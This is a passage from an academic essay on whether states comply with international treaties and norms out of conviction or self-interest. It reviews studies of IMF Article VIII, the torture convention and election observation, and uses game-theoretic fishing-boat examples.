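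They also reinterpret Mitchell's research on oil tankers, which the Chayeses' allies saw as a success for openness. Before the rules on tanks, ships discharged at least three times the legal limit of oil. Under the new rules, port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. Compliance became almost perfect, and the threat of losing money seems to have been a major reason.

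Downs and two colleagues later looked for the same pattern in fifty multilateral environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten mentioned specific sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth, which they estimated from how much members' conduct had changed since signing. The correlation between the scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

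Downs calls the measure of depth "admittedly crude". It counts every change since signing, including changes that would have happened anyway, for example because industry had found a cheaper substitute. It also measures results rather than what the agreement requires, so a strict agreement that everyone ignored would score as shallow, and a well-enforced one might score as deep because enforcement had made members comply.

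Even a perfect measure would show only that governments tend to attach penalties to deep agreements. Governments could be wrong to think the penalties are necessary. To test this, researchers would have to compare deep agreements that differ only in whether they have enforcement. Downs acknowledges that too few unenforced ones exist to do this on any scale, but he does cite a long series of ambitious, weakly enforced fishing agreements that members often broke.

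Downs also tested a claim closer to internalization. Some scholars argued that a treaty should begin with as many members and as few obligations as possible, because governments that deliberate together come to want more cooperation. They thought strict enforcement would spoil this process by turning members into adversaries. Downs and his colleagues found fourteen environmental agreements of this kind and seven that had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical inclusive agreement had achieved significantly less, and nearly a third of the fourteen appeared to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements had grown in membership by an average of 308 percent.

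This counts against the hope that discussion alone will reliably change what governments want. But twenty-one agreements is a small sample, and the founders of a small, strict agreement are likely to be the states that already cared most about the problem. Their greater success may be due as much to that concern as to the treaty's design.

### Which states join?

The same difficulty affects any comparison of a treaty's members with non-members. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares it to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If sick people take it and healthy people do not, the difference in their health afterwards is weak evidence of the drug's effect. With treaties, self-selection often makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because the states that join were already more likely to comply.

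Political scientists have argued about this for years using the example of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) governing agreement. A government that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments on the current account, such as payments for imports, which governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to do. The IMF does not directly reward members for accepting the article or punish them for declining, and a government that has accepted cannot formally withdraw. If governments behave differently after accepting, the promise itself may be the reason.

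Beth Simmons began the argument with *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), using yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 percent of yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for countries that had not. Much of that gap could reflect differences in wealth or economic stability, so Simmons used a logit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to compare countries in similar economic circumstances. Those that had accepted were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. She attributed this to reputation. A government that accepts Article VIII leads investors and traders to expect open payments, and it loses credibility with them if it then restricts payments.

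Von Stein re-examined the same data and found that countries changed before they accepted Article VIII. Over roughly the last four years before acceptance, the share that restricted payments fell from 70 percent to 31 percent. Once she allowed for economic conditions, countries in those four years behaved much like countries that had already accepted. This fits the IMF's practice of first encouraging a member to remove its restrictions and usually urging it to accept only afterward.

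Some of the reasons a government accepts Article VIII are hard to measure, such as its leaders' commitment to open markets. Von Stein's model estimates three things together: whether a country accepts, whether countries that have accepted restrict payments, and whether the others do. It allows unmeasured influences on acceptance to be correlated with unmeasured influences on restriction. For countries that had accepted, the correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured qualities that made a country more likely to accept also made it less likely to restrict. After this correction, acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens for countries that would have kept their payments open anyway.

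Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that intends to comply with a treaty is more likely to join it, and joining may still make it try harder to comply when conditions get worse. They also argued that the early changes could themselves be an effect of the treaty, since a government that plans to accept Article VIII may remove its restrictions beforehand to make sure it can manage without them.

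Von Stein had already addressed this argument. She reasoned that governments building a reputation for the years after acceptance would not relax their efforts once they had joined, yet restrictions were least common in the year of acceptance and became more common later. She adds that countries that eventually accepted had behaved differently from the rest long before accepting. Anticipation therefore seems less likely to be the main explanation, though some governments could still have acted in advance.

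The statistical objections are more damaging. Von Stein included a variable marking the years after a country accepted. Only countries that have accepted can have such years, so the variable predicts acceptance perfectly, and a model of this type then has no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins found 1,232 observations for which the model put the probability of acceptance above 0.999999. They also showed that most of the drop from Simmons's estimate came from other changes to the model, particularly in how it handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they removed the correction for unmeasured selection from von Stein's model, the first-year effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so selection accounted for about 4 points of the drop.

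For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins used matching, which pairs each country that accepted with a similar one that did not. They could observe 66 accepting countries from four years before acceptance to one year after. They looked for partners among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not accepted. The two countries in each pair had restricted payments equally often in the first four years and were similar in other ways, including openness to capital flows and membership of the world trade system, two rough signs of political will. In the year after acceptance, the accepting countries were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their partners.

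That is close to Simmons's original result, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small or very large. Simmons and Hopkins found partners for only 42 to 47 of the 66 countries, depending on how they filled in missing data. Matching also cannot adjust for differences the researchers did not measure. They acknowledge this and suggest that scholars study the paired countries closely to find out what else might have set them apart.

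Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, tried to address the weaknesses of both approaches. Like von Stein, they modelled acceptance and restriction together and allowed for unmeasured influences on both. But they made fewer assumptions about the form those influences took, tried many alternatives and kept the one that fitted best. They first tested the method on artificial data with a known effect and a hidden cause. Matching missed the true effect by 41 to 145 percent on average, and their method missed it by no more than 7 percent. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because the artificial data included a variable that influenced only whether a case received the treatment, and real data may not contain such a variable.

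Braumoeller and colleagues applied the method to 2,288 observations of IMF members. They estimated that accepting Article VIII made the countries that did so 5.9 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, on average, and that it would have made the countries that had not accepted 10.5 points less likely to do so. They take this gap as evidence of screening, since the countries that stayed out would have had to change their conduct more. They also find that the effect stayed between 5 and 10 points a year for about a decade, whereas in Simmons's original estimate it faded within five years.

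The four estimates measure slightly different things, so some disagreement is to be expected. Simmons and von Stein report effects by the time since a country last restricted payments, Simmons and Hopkins report them by the time since it accepted, and the 2018 figures are averages over many years. Together, the estimates make it fairly likely that acceptance has some effect of its own and that this effect is considerably smaller than the 50-point gap in the raw data. Its size remains uncertain because the estimates vary so much with the method.

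Article VIII is also only one promise, about one kind of economic policy. Yonatan Lupu's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013) studied human rights agreements and approached the problem of unmeasured preferences differently. Political scientists often infer legislators' views from their voting records. Lupu similarly inferred each state's preferences from its record of joining treaties, then compared states with similar preferences. He found that joining the convention on discrimination against women improved respect for women's rights, but he found no significant improvement from joining the Convention against Torture or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. There may be no general answer to whether treaties work, even within a single field of law.

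### What an effect would leave unexplained

If accepting Article VIII does make a country about 6 points less likely to restrict payments, it could do so in any of several ways described in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010), a review of the research. Governments may fear retaliation or worry about their reputation. Voters may learn of a breach from the treaty's monitoring body and turn against the government. Officials may also come to believe in the rule. Only the last of these is internalization, and comparing members with non-members cannot distinguish it from the others. Simmons herself attributed the effect of Article VIII to the fear of losing credibility with markets.

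Even evidence of "socialization" would not settle the matter. Simmons notes that scholars use the word for at least two things besides a change of belief: a system of rewards and punishments, and social pressure to behave as one's neighbours do. Kelman would have classed conduct that depends on either as compliance or identification rather than internalization.

The duration of an effect might help show whether a government has come to believe in a rule, since a government that believes in it should keep following it. Braumoeller and colleagues found an effect that lasted a decade, which fits this expectation but fits a lasting concern for reputation just as well. They also looked for signs that governments were internalizing the rule or becoming disenchanted with it, by letting the correlation between unmeasured influences on acceptance and unmeasured influences on restrictions change over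 time. Among countries that had accepted the rule, the unmeasured influences that favoured acceptance were associated with more restrictions. Braumoeller and colleagues suggest that enthusiasm may have declined after acceptance, perhaps because governments changed. A correlation between unmeasured influences is weak evidence about anyone's beliefs, but this one doesn't support the idea that belief grew with membership.

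Even if a treaty turned out to have no effect, its members might still believe in the rule. Von Stein imagines leaders who "convert" to the IMF's economic ideas, open up payments and accept Article VIII about four years later. These leaders would be following a norm they had internalized, but her method would attribute their conduct to selection, because their belief came before the legal promise and caused both the promise and the conduct. In some countries, the "political will" that researchers try to remove from their estimates could be the conviction that constructivists are looking for.

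Simmons points out that governments that never ratify a treaty may still internalize its norms, in which case comparing them with members would understate the treaty's influence. The 2018 analysis by Braumoeller and colleagues has a similar problem. To separate the effect of accepting Article VIII from the causes of acceptance, they assume that the spread of acceptance worldwide and within a region affects a country's restrictions only by making that country more likely to accept. That assumption would be false if officials absorbed the norm from neighbouring countries without accepting the article.

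## Can a convenient rule and a believed rule be told apart by conduct?

Comparisons of treaty members with non-members rely on what governments do, but governments can do the same thing for different reasons. A small change to the fishing-boat dilemma shows that this problem remains even if an observer sees every encounter between the two navies.

In the original dilemma, a navy gains 1 by attacking, whatever its rival does. Suppose that one state's leaders have come to believe that robbing fishermen is wrong, and that an attack costs them c in guilt, in the same units as the other payoffs. Their payoffs are then:

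| | Hold back | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 3 | 4 − c |
| Rival attacks | 1 | 2 − c |

If c is greater than 1, holding back is better in both rows. The convinced state spares its rival's boats even in a single encounter, with no threat of retaliation, and even while the rival is seizing its boats. But a state with no scruples would do the same if it thought the boats weren't worth a warship's time. If c is 5, the convinced state gets −1 from attacking a restrained rival, the same payoff Goldsmith and Posner gave a state with no wish to attack. An observer who recorded only attacks and restraint would have identical records for both states. This is called observational equivalence, where two explanations predict the same observed conduct.

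A weaker conviction can look like patience. Suppose c is between 0 and 1 and the two navies meet repeatedly, with permanent retaliation after any attack. By attacking, the state gains 1 − c now and loses 1 + c in every later period, so it holds back if

δ ≥ (1 − c)/2

When c is 0.5, the discount factor needed for restraint falls from one half to one quarter. A state with that scruple and a discount factor of 0.3 will hold back, and so will a state with no scruples and a discount factor of 0.6. Both will also retaliate if attacked.

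A bigger temptation may not separate states that believe in a rule from those that don't. Let m be a state's material gain from attacking, meaning everything it would get except its leaders' guilt, and let c be the weight of that guilt. In a single encounter, the state attacks when m is greater than c. Take a convinced state with m = 1 and c = 2, and an indifferent one with m = −1 and c = 0. If a rise in the price of fish adds 0.5 to m, both still hold back. If it adds 1.5, both attack. Their conduct depends only on m − c, which is the same for both, so an observer who sees only their conduct cannot work out m and c separately.

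The observer can tell them apart only by measuring m independently of the state's conduct, perhaps from fish prices, the cost of running a warship and court awards for captured boats. At a measured gain of 1.5, a state without scruples attacks, while the convinced state holds back. If a state holds back at that gain, a deterrent of at least 1.5 must have restrained it. That deterrent may not have been conscience, because any fear of retaliation or of neutral opinion that the observer failed to measure will look like part of c.

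### A preference left out on purpose

Goldsmith and Posner in effect set c at zero, at least for the guilt of breaking the law. In their 2021 essay, they explain that their book left open what states want, except that it excluded a preference for complying with international law. They did not deny that leaders or citizens have such a preference, and called its existence "an empirical question that we do not purport to resolve."

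One reason was that they wanted to keep the assumptions simple. They also thought it "unenlightening" to explain compliance by a preference for complying, because such a preference does not explain why states keep some rules and break others.

The first reason is a good one, because if a model without scruples reproduces the historical record, scruples aren't needed to explain it. But states may still have had scruples, since a model that includes them, with c at 5, would reproduce the record too. A study that leaves out a possible cause cannot show that the cause had no effect, so Goldsmith and Posner's 1999 conclusion that custom does not influence states needed more support than this.

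The second reason counts against simply assuming that every state that complies does so out of conviction. It is weaker if researchers can say beforehand where conviction should be strong. They might record which naval academies teach the rule, or how long a country's officers have served under it, and then predict which navies will refrain from seizing boats and how much temptation they will resist. Explanations based on interest must meet the same standard. Saying that a navy began seizing boats because its interests had changed explains just as little if the seizures are the only evidence of the change.

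Goldsmith and Posner's definition of state interest excludes only the wish to obey international law as such. If a leader thinks it cruel to take a poor man's boat, and would think so even if no law mentioned fishing, that preference still counts as part of the state's interest. An internalized moral norm could therefore explain all of a navy's restraint, and Goldsmith and Posner could still count the case as self-interest.

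### Circular arguments on both sides

Critics have accused Goldsmith and Posner of assuming what they should have shown and of defining "interest" so broadly that nothing could refute them. Norman and Trachtman make the first charge when they call the argument about custom tautological. *The Limits of Their World*, Hockett's (2006) hostile review of Goldsmith and Posner's book, states the general standard on which the second charge relies: a theory that no conceivable evidence could show to be false is trivial, and a rational choice model becomes informative only when its author specifies preferences that others can check.

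The two charges cannot both hold against the same definition of interest. Farrell quotes a narrow one from a later book by Posner alone, in which the national interest is "a combination of security, wealth and similar goods". A theory built on that definition could be shown to be wrong. A navy that passed up a rich and undefended fishing fleet year after year would count against it, as long as "similar goods" did not include a clear conscience. If interest means whatever leaders prefer, as it does in the 2005 book, then the navy's leaders must have preferred to leave the fleet alone, and the case is no evidence against the theory. The critics are right to object when rationalists use the narrow meaning to make a claim and the wide one to defend it.

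Norman and Trachtman define self-interest broadly, as states pursuing their preferences, which "could be other-regarding or altruistic". This makes room for law in a rationalist model, but it also counts a state that acts from pure conviction as self-interested, so the model cannot help anyone tell conviction from convenience. They usefully point out that Goldsmith and Posner seem to assume a purity of motive that may not exist. Suppose a navy would gain 1 by attacking, but its leaders would lose 0.5 to guilt and expect to lose 0.6 in reputation. Neither loss alone would stop them, but the two together do. There is then no good answer to whether the navy held back from belief or from self-interest, because both were needed to prevent the attack.

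Hockett also objects that anyone who explains officials' conduct without regard to the meaning they give it must suppose either that hidden causes move them or that they are being dishonest, and Hockett thinks an accusation of dishonesty needs strong independent evidence. That rule is reasonable for reading a diary but too generous for a diplomatic note, which a government writes in order to be believed. Hockett does grant that even a tautological theory can have value by showing what follows from its premises. Goldsmith and Posner's games do at least this much, since they show that two selfish navies could keep a truce over fishing boats, which many people would not have expected.

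Explaining compliance by internalization can also be circular. If the only evidence that a rule belongs to a state's "value set" is that the state follows it, then the value set is another name for the conduct it was supposed to explain. "Legitimacy" has the same weakness. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd (1999) complains that scholars sympathetic to the idea used the word without saying how legitimacy works or how it differs from other motives.

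Hurd defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or institution, whether because of what the rule requires or because of who made it and how. He contrasts legitimacy with coercion and self-interest. Everyone who pursues goals has interests, so Hurd uses a stricter sense of self-interest, in which an actor values a rule only for its benefits and keeps calculating whether the rule is still beneficial. Without some such restriction, he points out, no behaviour could contradict the claim that states are self-interested. Under the stricter definition, rationalists and their opponents disagree about whether officials actually make these calculations, which researchers might be able to observe.

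Hurd also rejects the seemingly obvious test of whether a state will keep a rule against its own interests. He calls the idea inconsistent, because a state that has internalized a rule has changed its view of its interests and feels no conflict. This is right if interests include everything the state's leaders care about. But we can still test whether the state keeps the rule when m, the material gain from breaking it, is positive. An outsider can see the gain the leaders gave up, even though they may feel no conflict.

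### How legitimacy could be studied

The Chayeses had written that no calculation could give a rigorous, non-circular answer to whether a state kept a treaty only when doing so suited it. Hurd thinks this goes too far, because if the difference between motives matters, it must presumably have some observable effect. He discusses five methods and finds all of them imperfect. Counting how often states comply is the least useful, because a compliance rate doesn't show why they comply. In three others, researchers examine the reasons states give for complying, the excuses they give for not complying, and whether other powerful actors defend an institution under threat.

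The fifth is to eliminate other explanations, as Hurd does for the rule that states respect one another's borders. If only force kept borders in place, weak states should keep disappearing. Yet many borders are undefended, Canada could not stop an American invasion, and by 1999 conquest had removed only one recognised state since 1945, South Vietnam. Hurd acknowledges that self-interest could also explain this pattern, since conquest may not pay in a modern economy, voters may object, war may disrupt trade, and a government may want a reputation for keeping rules. He sets these explanations aside because foreign ministries hardly ever consider whether to reject sovereignty. They take borders in general for granted, which he reads as a sign that they accept them as legitimate.

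Hurd's argument is strong against coercion as an explanation for compliance but much weaker against self-interest, because people also stop calculating when the answer is obvious. A company's directors don't regularly discuss whether to burn down their factory, and their silence isn't evidence of a moral commitment. Similarly, if invading Canada would plainly be a disaster for the United States, American officials don't need a norm to rule it out. Hurd's evidence counts against the claim that states constantly recalculate, but many rationalists would accept an account in which officials work out once that a rule serves their state's interests and then follow it from habit.

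His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Like Keohane and Martin, he objects to presuming one motive because another is hard to prove. He adds that explaining a state's conduct "as if" it came from self-interest does not show that it did.

### Five tests and what each leaves open

A better test looks at cases where a believer and a calculator would behave differently, such as when a state's interests change. If a storm sinks the rival's navy, the rival can no longer retaliate, and a state that held back only out of fear should start seizing boats. Hurd likewise expects states that follow rules for the payoff to change their conduct drastically when the payoff changes. Continued restraint would be some evidence of belief, but it would also fit a government that expects its rival to rebuild, or an admiralty that has not yet changed its orders. The test can also miss real belief.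 The convinced state with c = 2 attacked when the gain reached 2.5, though its leaders still thought it wrong.

Behavior in secret can also help distinguish belief from convenience. A captain who meets an enemy fishing boat in fog, with no other ship in sight, can rob it at little risk. One who spares it has passed a version of Kelman's surveillance test. But crews talk, and even a small risk can deter a captain who doesn't believe in the rule. If robbing the boat would gain the captain 1 and being caught would lose 10, self-interest favors restraint whenever the chance of discovery is above one in ten. Researchers also have to find out what the captain did when he thought nobody would know. This is harder for restraint, which usually leaves no evidence, than for breaches such as Japan's oversized cruisers, which can be discovered by measuring the ships.

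Cases that nobody foresaw when the rule took shape may be more revealing. Suppose a custom protects fishing boats under sail, and then boats with engines appear. A government that saw the custom as a bargain might say it never covered engines. One that had accepted the reason for it, that war should not take away poor people's living, would be expected to spare the new boats too. But a calculating government might also spare them, because it owns some and expects its rival to copy whichever reading it adopts. A government that believed in the rule might have internalized only its letter and feel free to seize anything with an engine. The test is fair only if researchers write down what the norm implies for the new case before they learn what the government did.

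Records of private deliberation are the best evidence of motive. Hurd distrusts what leaders say afterwards, because some want to look like good international citizens and others like hard-headed operators. Minutes and diaries from the time are better, but officials in a closed meeting are still trying to persuade each other. A minister who thinks a seizure is wrong may talk about its consequences because that will persuade the cabinet, and one who fears the consequences may talk about law for the same reason. Edward Bates's diary, for example, records what he argued to colleagues about the *Trent* as well as what he thought. Silence in the records is also ambiguous, because officials may have taken the norm for granted or seen no gain in breaking it.

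The last test is how states behave after a breach. A government that breaks a rule may still feel a need to argue that it complied, and Hurd suggests that researchers could use such excuses to measure a norm's hold, if they could separate them from lip service. He also borrows from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe the idea that an institution is legitimate when other centres of power come to its aid, as when an army declares its loyalty to the constitution during a crisis. States that defend a broken rule may believe in it, fear becoming the next victim, or enjoy condemning an enemy. Self-interest is a harder explanation to sustain when a state criticises an ally over a rule that does not protect it, knowing that it will suffer for speaking up. In a repeated dilemma, a self-interested navy attacks after being attacked, while a navy with c above 1 continues to hold back. But the victim's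 response distinguishes the two only if the norm forbids reprisals, and many rules of war have allowed them.

No single result would settle whether a government believes in a rule, though several might shift a reasonable person's opinion. How far each should shift it depends on how much more likely the result is if officials believe in the rule than if they do not. To use invented figures, suppose an observer starts with a 20 percent chance that a government believes in the rule, and thinks secret restraint is 60 percent likely if it does and 20 percent likely if it does not. Seeing secret restraint triples the odds of belief from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which raises the chance to about 43 percent. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to about 69 percent. Ordinary compliance that is 90 percent likely either way leaves the chance at 20 percent, however often the observer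 sees it. Independent results are hard to get in practice. A government that worries about its reputation might hold back in secret for fear of a leak and also condemn a friend's breach to look principled, so the second result would add less than calculated here.

### A score for adopting a norm

Political scientists who compare many countries cannot read every cabinet's minutes, so they usually measure norms by what governments enact. *Reconciling the Theoretical and Empirical Study of International Norms* (Girard 2020) improved on the common practice of relying on a single indicator. It used 13 laws and policies to measure the norm that lesbian, gay and bisexual people should be treated equally, covering 196 countries from 1990 to 2017.

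The method comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of unequal difficulty. Here countries take the place of students and laws take the place of questions. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that country i has law j is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the country's unobserved level of adoption, b is how difficult the law is to pass, and a is how sharply the law separates high adopters from low ones. A country whose θ equals a law's difficulty has an even chance of having that law. With a equal to 1, a country one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. Girard's version is Bayesian and dynamic, which means that it combines the data with prior expectations and allows a country's level to develop over time. A country therefore gets more credit for a law that few others have managed to pass than for one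 that nearly everybody has.

This is a better measure of adoption than any one law, but it cannot show why a government adopted the norm. Two countries might pass the same laws in the same years, one because its legislators think equal treatment is right and the other because its legislators want to improve the country's chances of joining the European Union. Both would have the same θ, because the model uses only the laws as data. Conviction raises θ, but so does any other reason for passing the laws, just as restraint at sea revealed only the difference m − c and not m or c separately. Another ten laws or twenty years of data would make the estimate of θ more precise but would not separate these motives.

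Girard reports results broadly consistent with what norm theorists expected. They support claims about how adoption of the norm varied across countries and over time. They would support a claim about belief only if combined with one of the tests above, for example if a country's score held steady after it joined the Union and its government had less to gain from pleasing the other members.

*Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (2019) proposes measuring beliefs and rhetoric as well as actions, among ordinary publics as well as governments. Its subject is the robustness of norms, for which broad support matters whatever the motive. For studying internalization, the evidence about belief is the valuable addition. But rhetoric may be insincere, and a public can believe in a rule that its government follows for other reasons.

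*Experimentally Testing Theories of Norm Internalization in IR* (2025), a Chicago thesis, measures how quickly people respond in an online experiment rather than examining government conduct. Its results cast "substantial doubt" on whether the norms that international relations scholars describe as internalized really are. Reaction times at least offer evidence about people's thinking that is separate from their compliance. But people recruited online rarely make decisions for states, and a slow answer may only mean that they had never thought about the question.

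## Do states' legal and moral arguments show what they believe?

Since conduct alone rarely reveals a motive, lawyers and political scientists also study what governments say. International lawyers have to, because a practice counts as customary law only if states follow it from a sense of legal obligation, known as *opinio juris*. The International Court of Justice applied this test in 1969, in a dispute over how to divide the North Sea bed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted West Germany to accept a particular method, and pointed to other states that had used it. The Court replied that governments follow many rules of ceremony and protocol almost without exception, but from courtesy, convenience or tradition rather than legal duty. It found no evidence that states had used the method because they thought the law required it.

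Such evidence is scarce, so lawyers have often inferred the sense of obligation from the practice. It is then circular to explain the practice by that sense of obligation. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, advised lawyers to establish the practice and the sense of obligation (*opinio juris*) separately. Most of its examples of evidence for *opinio juris* are things governments say or write, such as public statements, diplomatic notes and the opinions of government lawyers.

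Using governments' statements as evidence of belief avoids the circularity of inferring belief from the behaviour it is meant to explain, but governments may not mean what they say. Sincerity hardly matters to a court, which can fairly hold a government to a rule it has publicly accepted, just as a buyer who signs a contract without intending to pay still owes the money. In Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice held that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception confirms the rule, whether or not the defence is a good one. That is a sensible way to decide what the law is, but such a defence is weak evidence of what officials believe, since a government with no respect for the rule could offer the same one.

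### Why a government with no beliefs would still talk about law

Critics of the rationalists reply that if states cared only about power and wealth, everyone would know it, moral and legal arguments would persuade nobody, and governments would stop making them. Goldsmith and Posner (2002) argued instead, in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, that selfish governments could keep using such language even if none of them wanted to comply with law or morality.

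Rationalist critics relied on two kinds of model to explain these arguments. In the first, called cheap talk, making a statement brings no penalty or reward in itself, but it can still help states coordinate. Two navies that both want a dividing line at sea have no reason to mislead each other about where they think it runs. Legal terms help because both sides already understand them.

Signalling models deal with the harder case, in which a government has something to hide. Return to the fishing-boat dilemma, and suppose that one navy does not know whether its rival is patient enough to keep a truce. It puts the chance at 60 percent. With the earlier payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8, its choices in the first encounter are worth the following over time:

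| | Rival is patient | Rival is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back first | 15 | 9 |
| Attack first | 12 | 10 |

The navy does better by holding back if there is at least a 25 percent chance that its rival is patient, so at 60 percent it holds back.

Now suppose that before they meet, the rival can declare, without reducing its payoff, that robbing poor fishermen violates the law of nations. If it stayed silent, the navy would conclude that it was impatient and attack at once. A patient rival makes the declaration because it wants the truce. An impatient rival makes it too, because it can then rob an unresisting fleet once, for a payoff of 4 instead of 2. Since both kinds of rival make the declaration, the navy learns nothing from hearing it and still puts the chance that the rival is patient at 60 percent.

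Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, because different types of actor all send the same message. It answers the critics' question about why governments say things that nobody takes at face value. But it depends on listeners treating silence as a bad sign. If they ignored declarations, nobody would need to make them, and that would be an equilibrium too. The model shows that insincere talk could persist among selfish states. This rebuts the argument that the talk must be sincere, but it gives no reason to think that any particular government is insincere.

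The arithmetic also works whatever the declaration is about, so compliments to the rival's king would do as well if everyone expected them. Governments may talk about law and morality because some of their listeners, such as voters, judges or their own soldiers, care about them. If so, even a government's insincere arguments depend on those listeners' sincere beliefs.

A declaration can be more informative if making it lowers the speaker's payoff. In the example, an impatient rival gains 2 by being trusted, while a patient rival with a discount factor of 0.8 gains 5, because it gets a lasting truce worth 15 instead of a lasting conflict worth 10. If making the declaration lowered the rival's payoff by 3, only the patient rival would make it. Listeners would learn that the rival was patient, but they still would not know whether it thought robbing fishermen was wrong.

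### Dictators who sign the torture convention

Several researchers have found that among dictatorships, those that torture more are more likely to join the United Nations Convention against Torture, which came into force in 1987. Some of these researchers suggested that joining had no downside for a dictator. If so, nearly all dictatorships should have joined, but 74 of the 129 authoritarian regimes in one dataset for 1985 to 1996 never did.

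Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture*, argue that dictators sign the convention to deter their opponents. It obliges members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers, so a dictator who signs has more to fear if he falls from power and flees abroad. This risk matters less to a dictator who will do whatever it takes to stay in power, so signing shows the opposition that he does not expect to lose. They then become less willing to risk fighting him.

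A simplified version of their model, with invented figures, shows how this works. Suppose a ruthless dictator has a 10 percent chance of losing office, a weaker one has a 50 percent chance, and frightening the opposition is worth 3 to either. If a fallen dictator would lose 10 from being prosecuted, the expected loss from signing is 1 for the ruthless one and 5 for the weaker one, so only the ruthless one signs. If the loss from prosecution were 4, both would sign, and if it were 40, neither would. In the middle range, signing identifies the dictators most willing to torture. This reverses the usual selection effect, because the states that join are the ones least likely to comply.

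Hollyer and Rosendorff's data fit parts of this account better than others. Before signing, eventual signatories were about 15 percentage points more likely than other regimes to receive the worst score on a three-point torture scale, meaning at least fifty reported cases in a year. This difference was borderline statistically significant. Signatories also lasted longer. At any given time, their estimated risk of losing power was roughly half that of similar regimes that had not signed. Hollyer and Rosendorff warn against reading this as an effect of signing, since their theory predicts that more tenacious regimes will sign.

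The evidence that signing frightens the opposition is weaker. Deaths in civil wars fell sharply in the year after a government signed, but very few countries in the data were fighting a civil war when they signed. Of 28 estimates for strikes, riots, revolutions and other unrest, 23 pointed to a decline, though hardly any were statistically significant. Torture seems to have fallen slightly after signing on one scale and showed no clear change on the other.

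The political scientist James Vreeland had proposed a different explanation for the same pattern. He argued that where dictatorships allow opposition parties, more people speak out and so more are tortured, and the parties also press the government to sign. When he controlled for the parties and other factors, the link between torture and signing was no longer statistically significant. Hollyer and Rosendorff answer that the link's estimated size barely changed, and that torture and opposition parties are too closely correlated in the data for the method to separate them. The dispute is hard to settle with so few regimes, but neither explanation requires any dictator to think that torture is wrong.

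Other kinds of government may sign for other reasons. Beth Simmons argued in a 2009 book that countries generally ratify human rights treaties because they intend to comply, and she called states that ratify but still torture "false positives". Even so, a signature on its own is poor evidence that a government believes in a treaty's norms, and a dictatorship's signature may be evidence that it doesn't.

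### Inviting the observers and cheating anyway

Election observation shows how a norm can spread among governments that do not share its purpose. In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States to observe an election, and both refused. By 2006, international observers attended more than 80 percent of the world's elections, according to Hyde's *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011). Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, Slobodan Milošević in Yugoslavia and Alberto Fujimori in Peru all invited reputable observers and were condemned for fraud.

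In Hyde's data on 1,759 elections in 157 countries from 1960 to 2006, critical reports by observers became more common, but invitations to observers did not become rarer. Nobody forced leaders to issue these invitations, and observers could hardly work without one, so a leader who planned to cheat might be expected to keep them out.

Hyde explains this by analogy with the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay much for either, so the owners of good cars look for a way to prove their quality. As Western governments began to reward democracies with aid, trade and membership of international organisations, leaders who were moving towards democracy invited observers to help prove that they meant it. Other leaders copied them to get the same benefits. Eventually foreign governments assumed that any honest government would invite observers, and treated a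 refusal as an admission of dishonesty. After Iran held its 2009 election without observers, Barack Obama cited their absence as a reason for doubting the result.

This is close to the pooling equilibrium, except that an invitation is riskier for a government that cheats than for an honest one, because observers may catch the cheating and their reports can do damage. Marinov and Hyde (2014), in *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, found that protests after an election were more likely and lasted longer when observers had criticised it. Many leaders apparently still preferred the risk of being caught to being presumed guilty.

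The result gives some support to both sides of the debate over norms. Hyde treats election observation as a real norm, with shared expectations about how a democratic government behaves, and it changed conduct by bringing foreigners into polling stations otherwise closed to them. Yet in her account it did not need the kind of campaign by norm entrepreneurs that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, and it spread without most of the governments that cheated coming to believe in honest elections. If Hyde is right, nearly all states can adopt a norm even when many of them do not believe in what it stands for.

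### Obeying the law and evading the norm

Governments can also obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Búzás (2018), in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance*, calls this evasion. A treaty never captures a social norm perfectly, so some conduct violates the norm without breaking the law. A government pressed by one group to violate the norm and by another to respect it can choose such conduct to satisfy the first group, then tell the second that everything was legal.

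One of Búzás's cases is France's expulsion of Roma immigrants, mostly citizens of Romania and Bulgaria. European law let France send home citizens of other member states under certain conditions, but barred it from singling out an ethnic group. Búzás argues that France technically obeyed the law while violating the norm of racial equality. His later book, *Evading International Norms*, covers the expulsions from 2007 to 2017.

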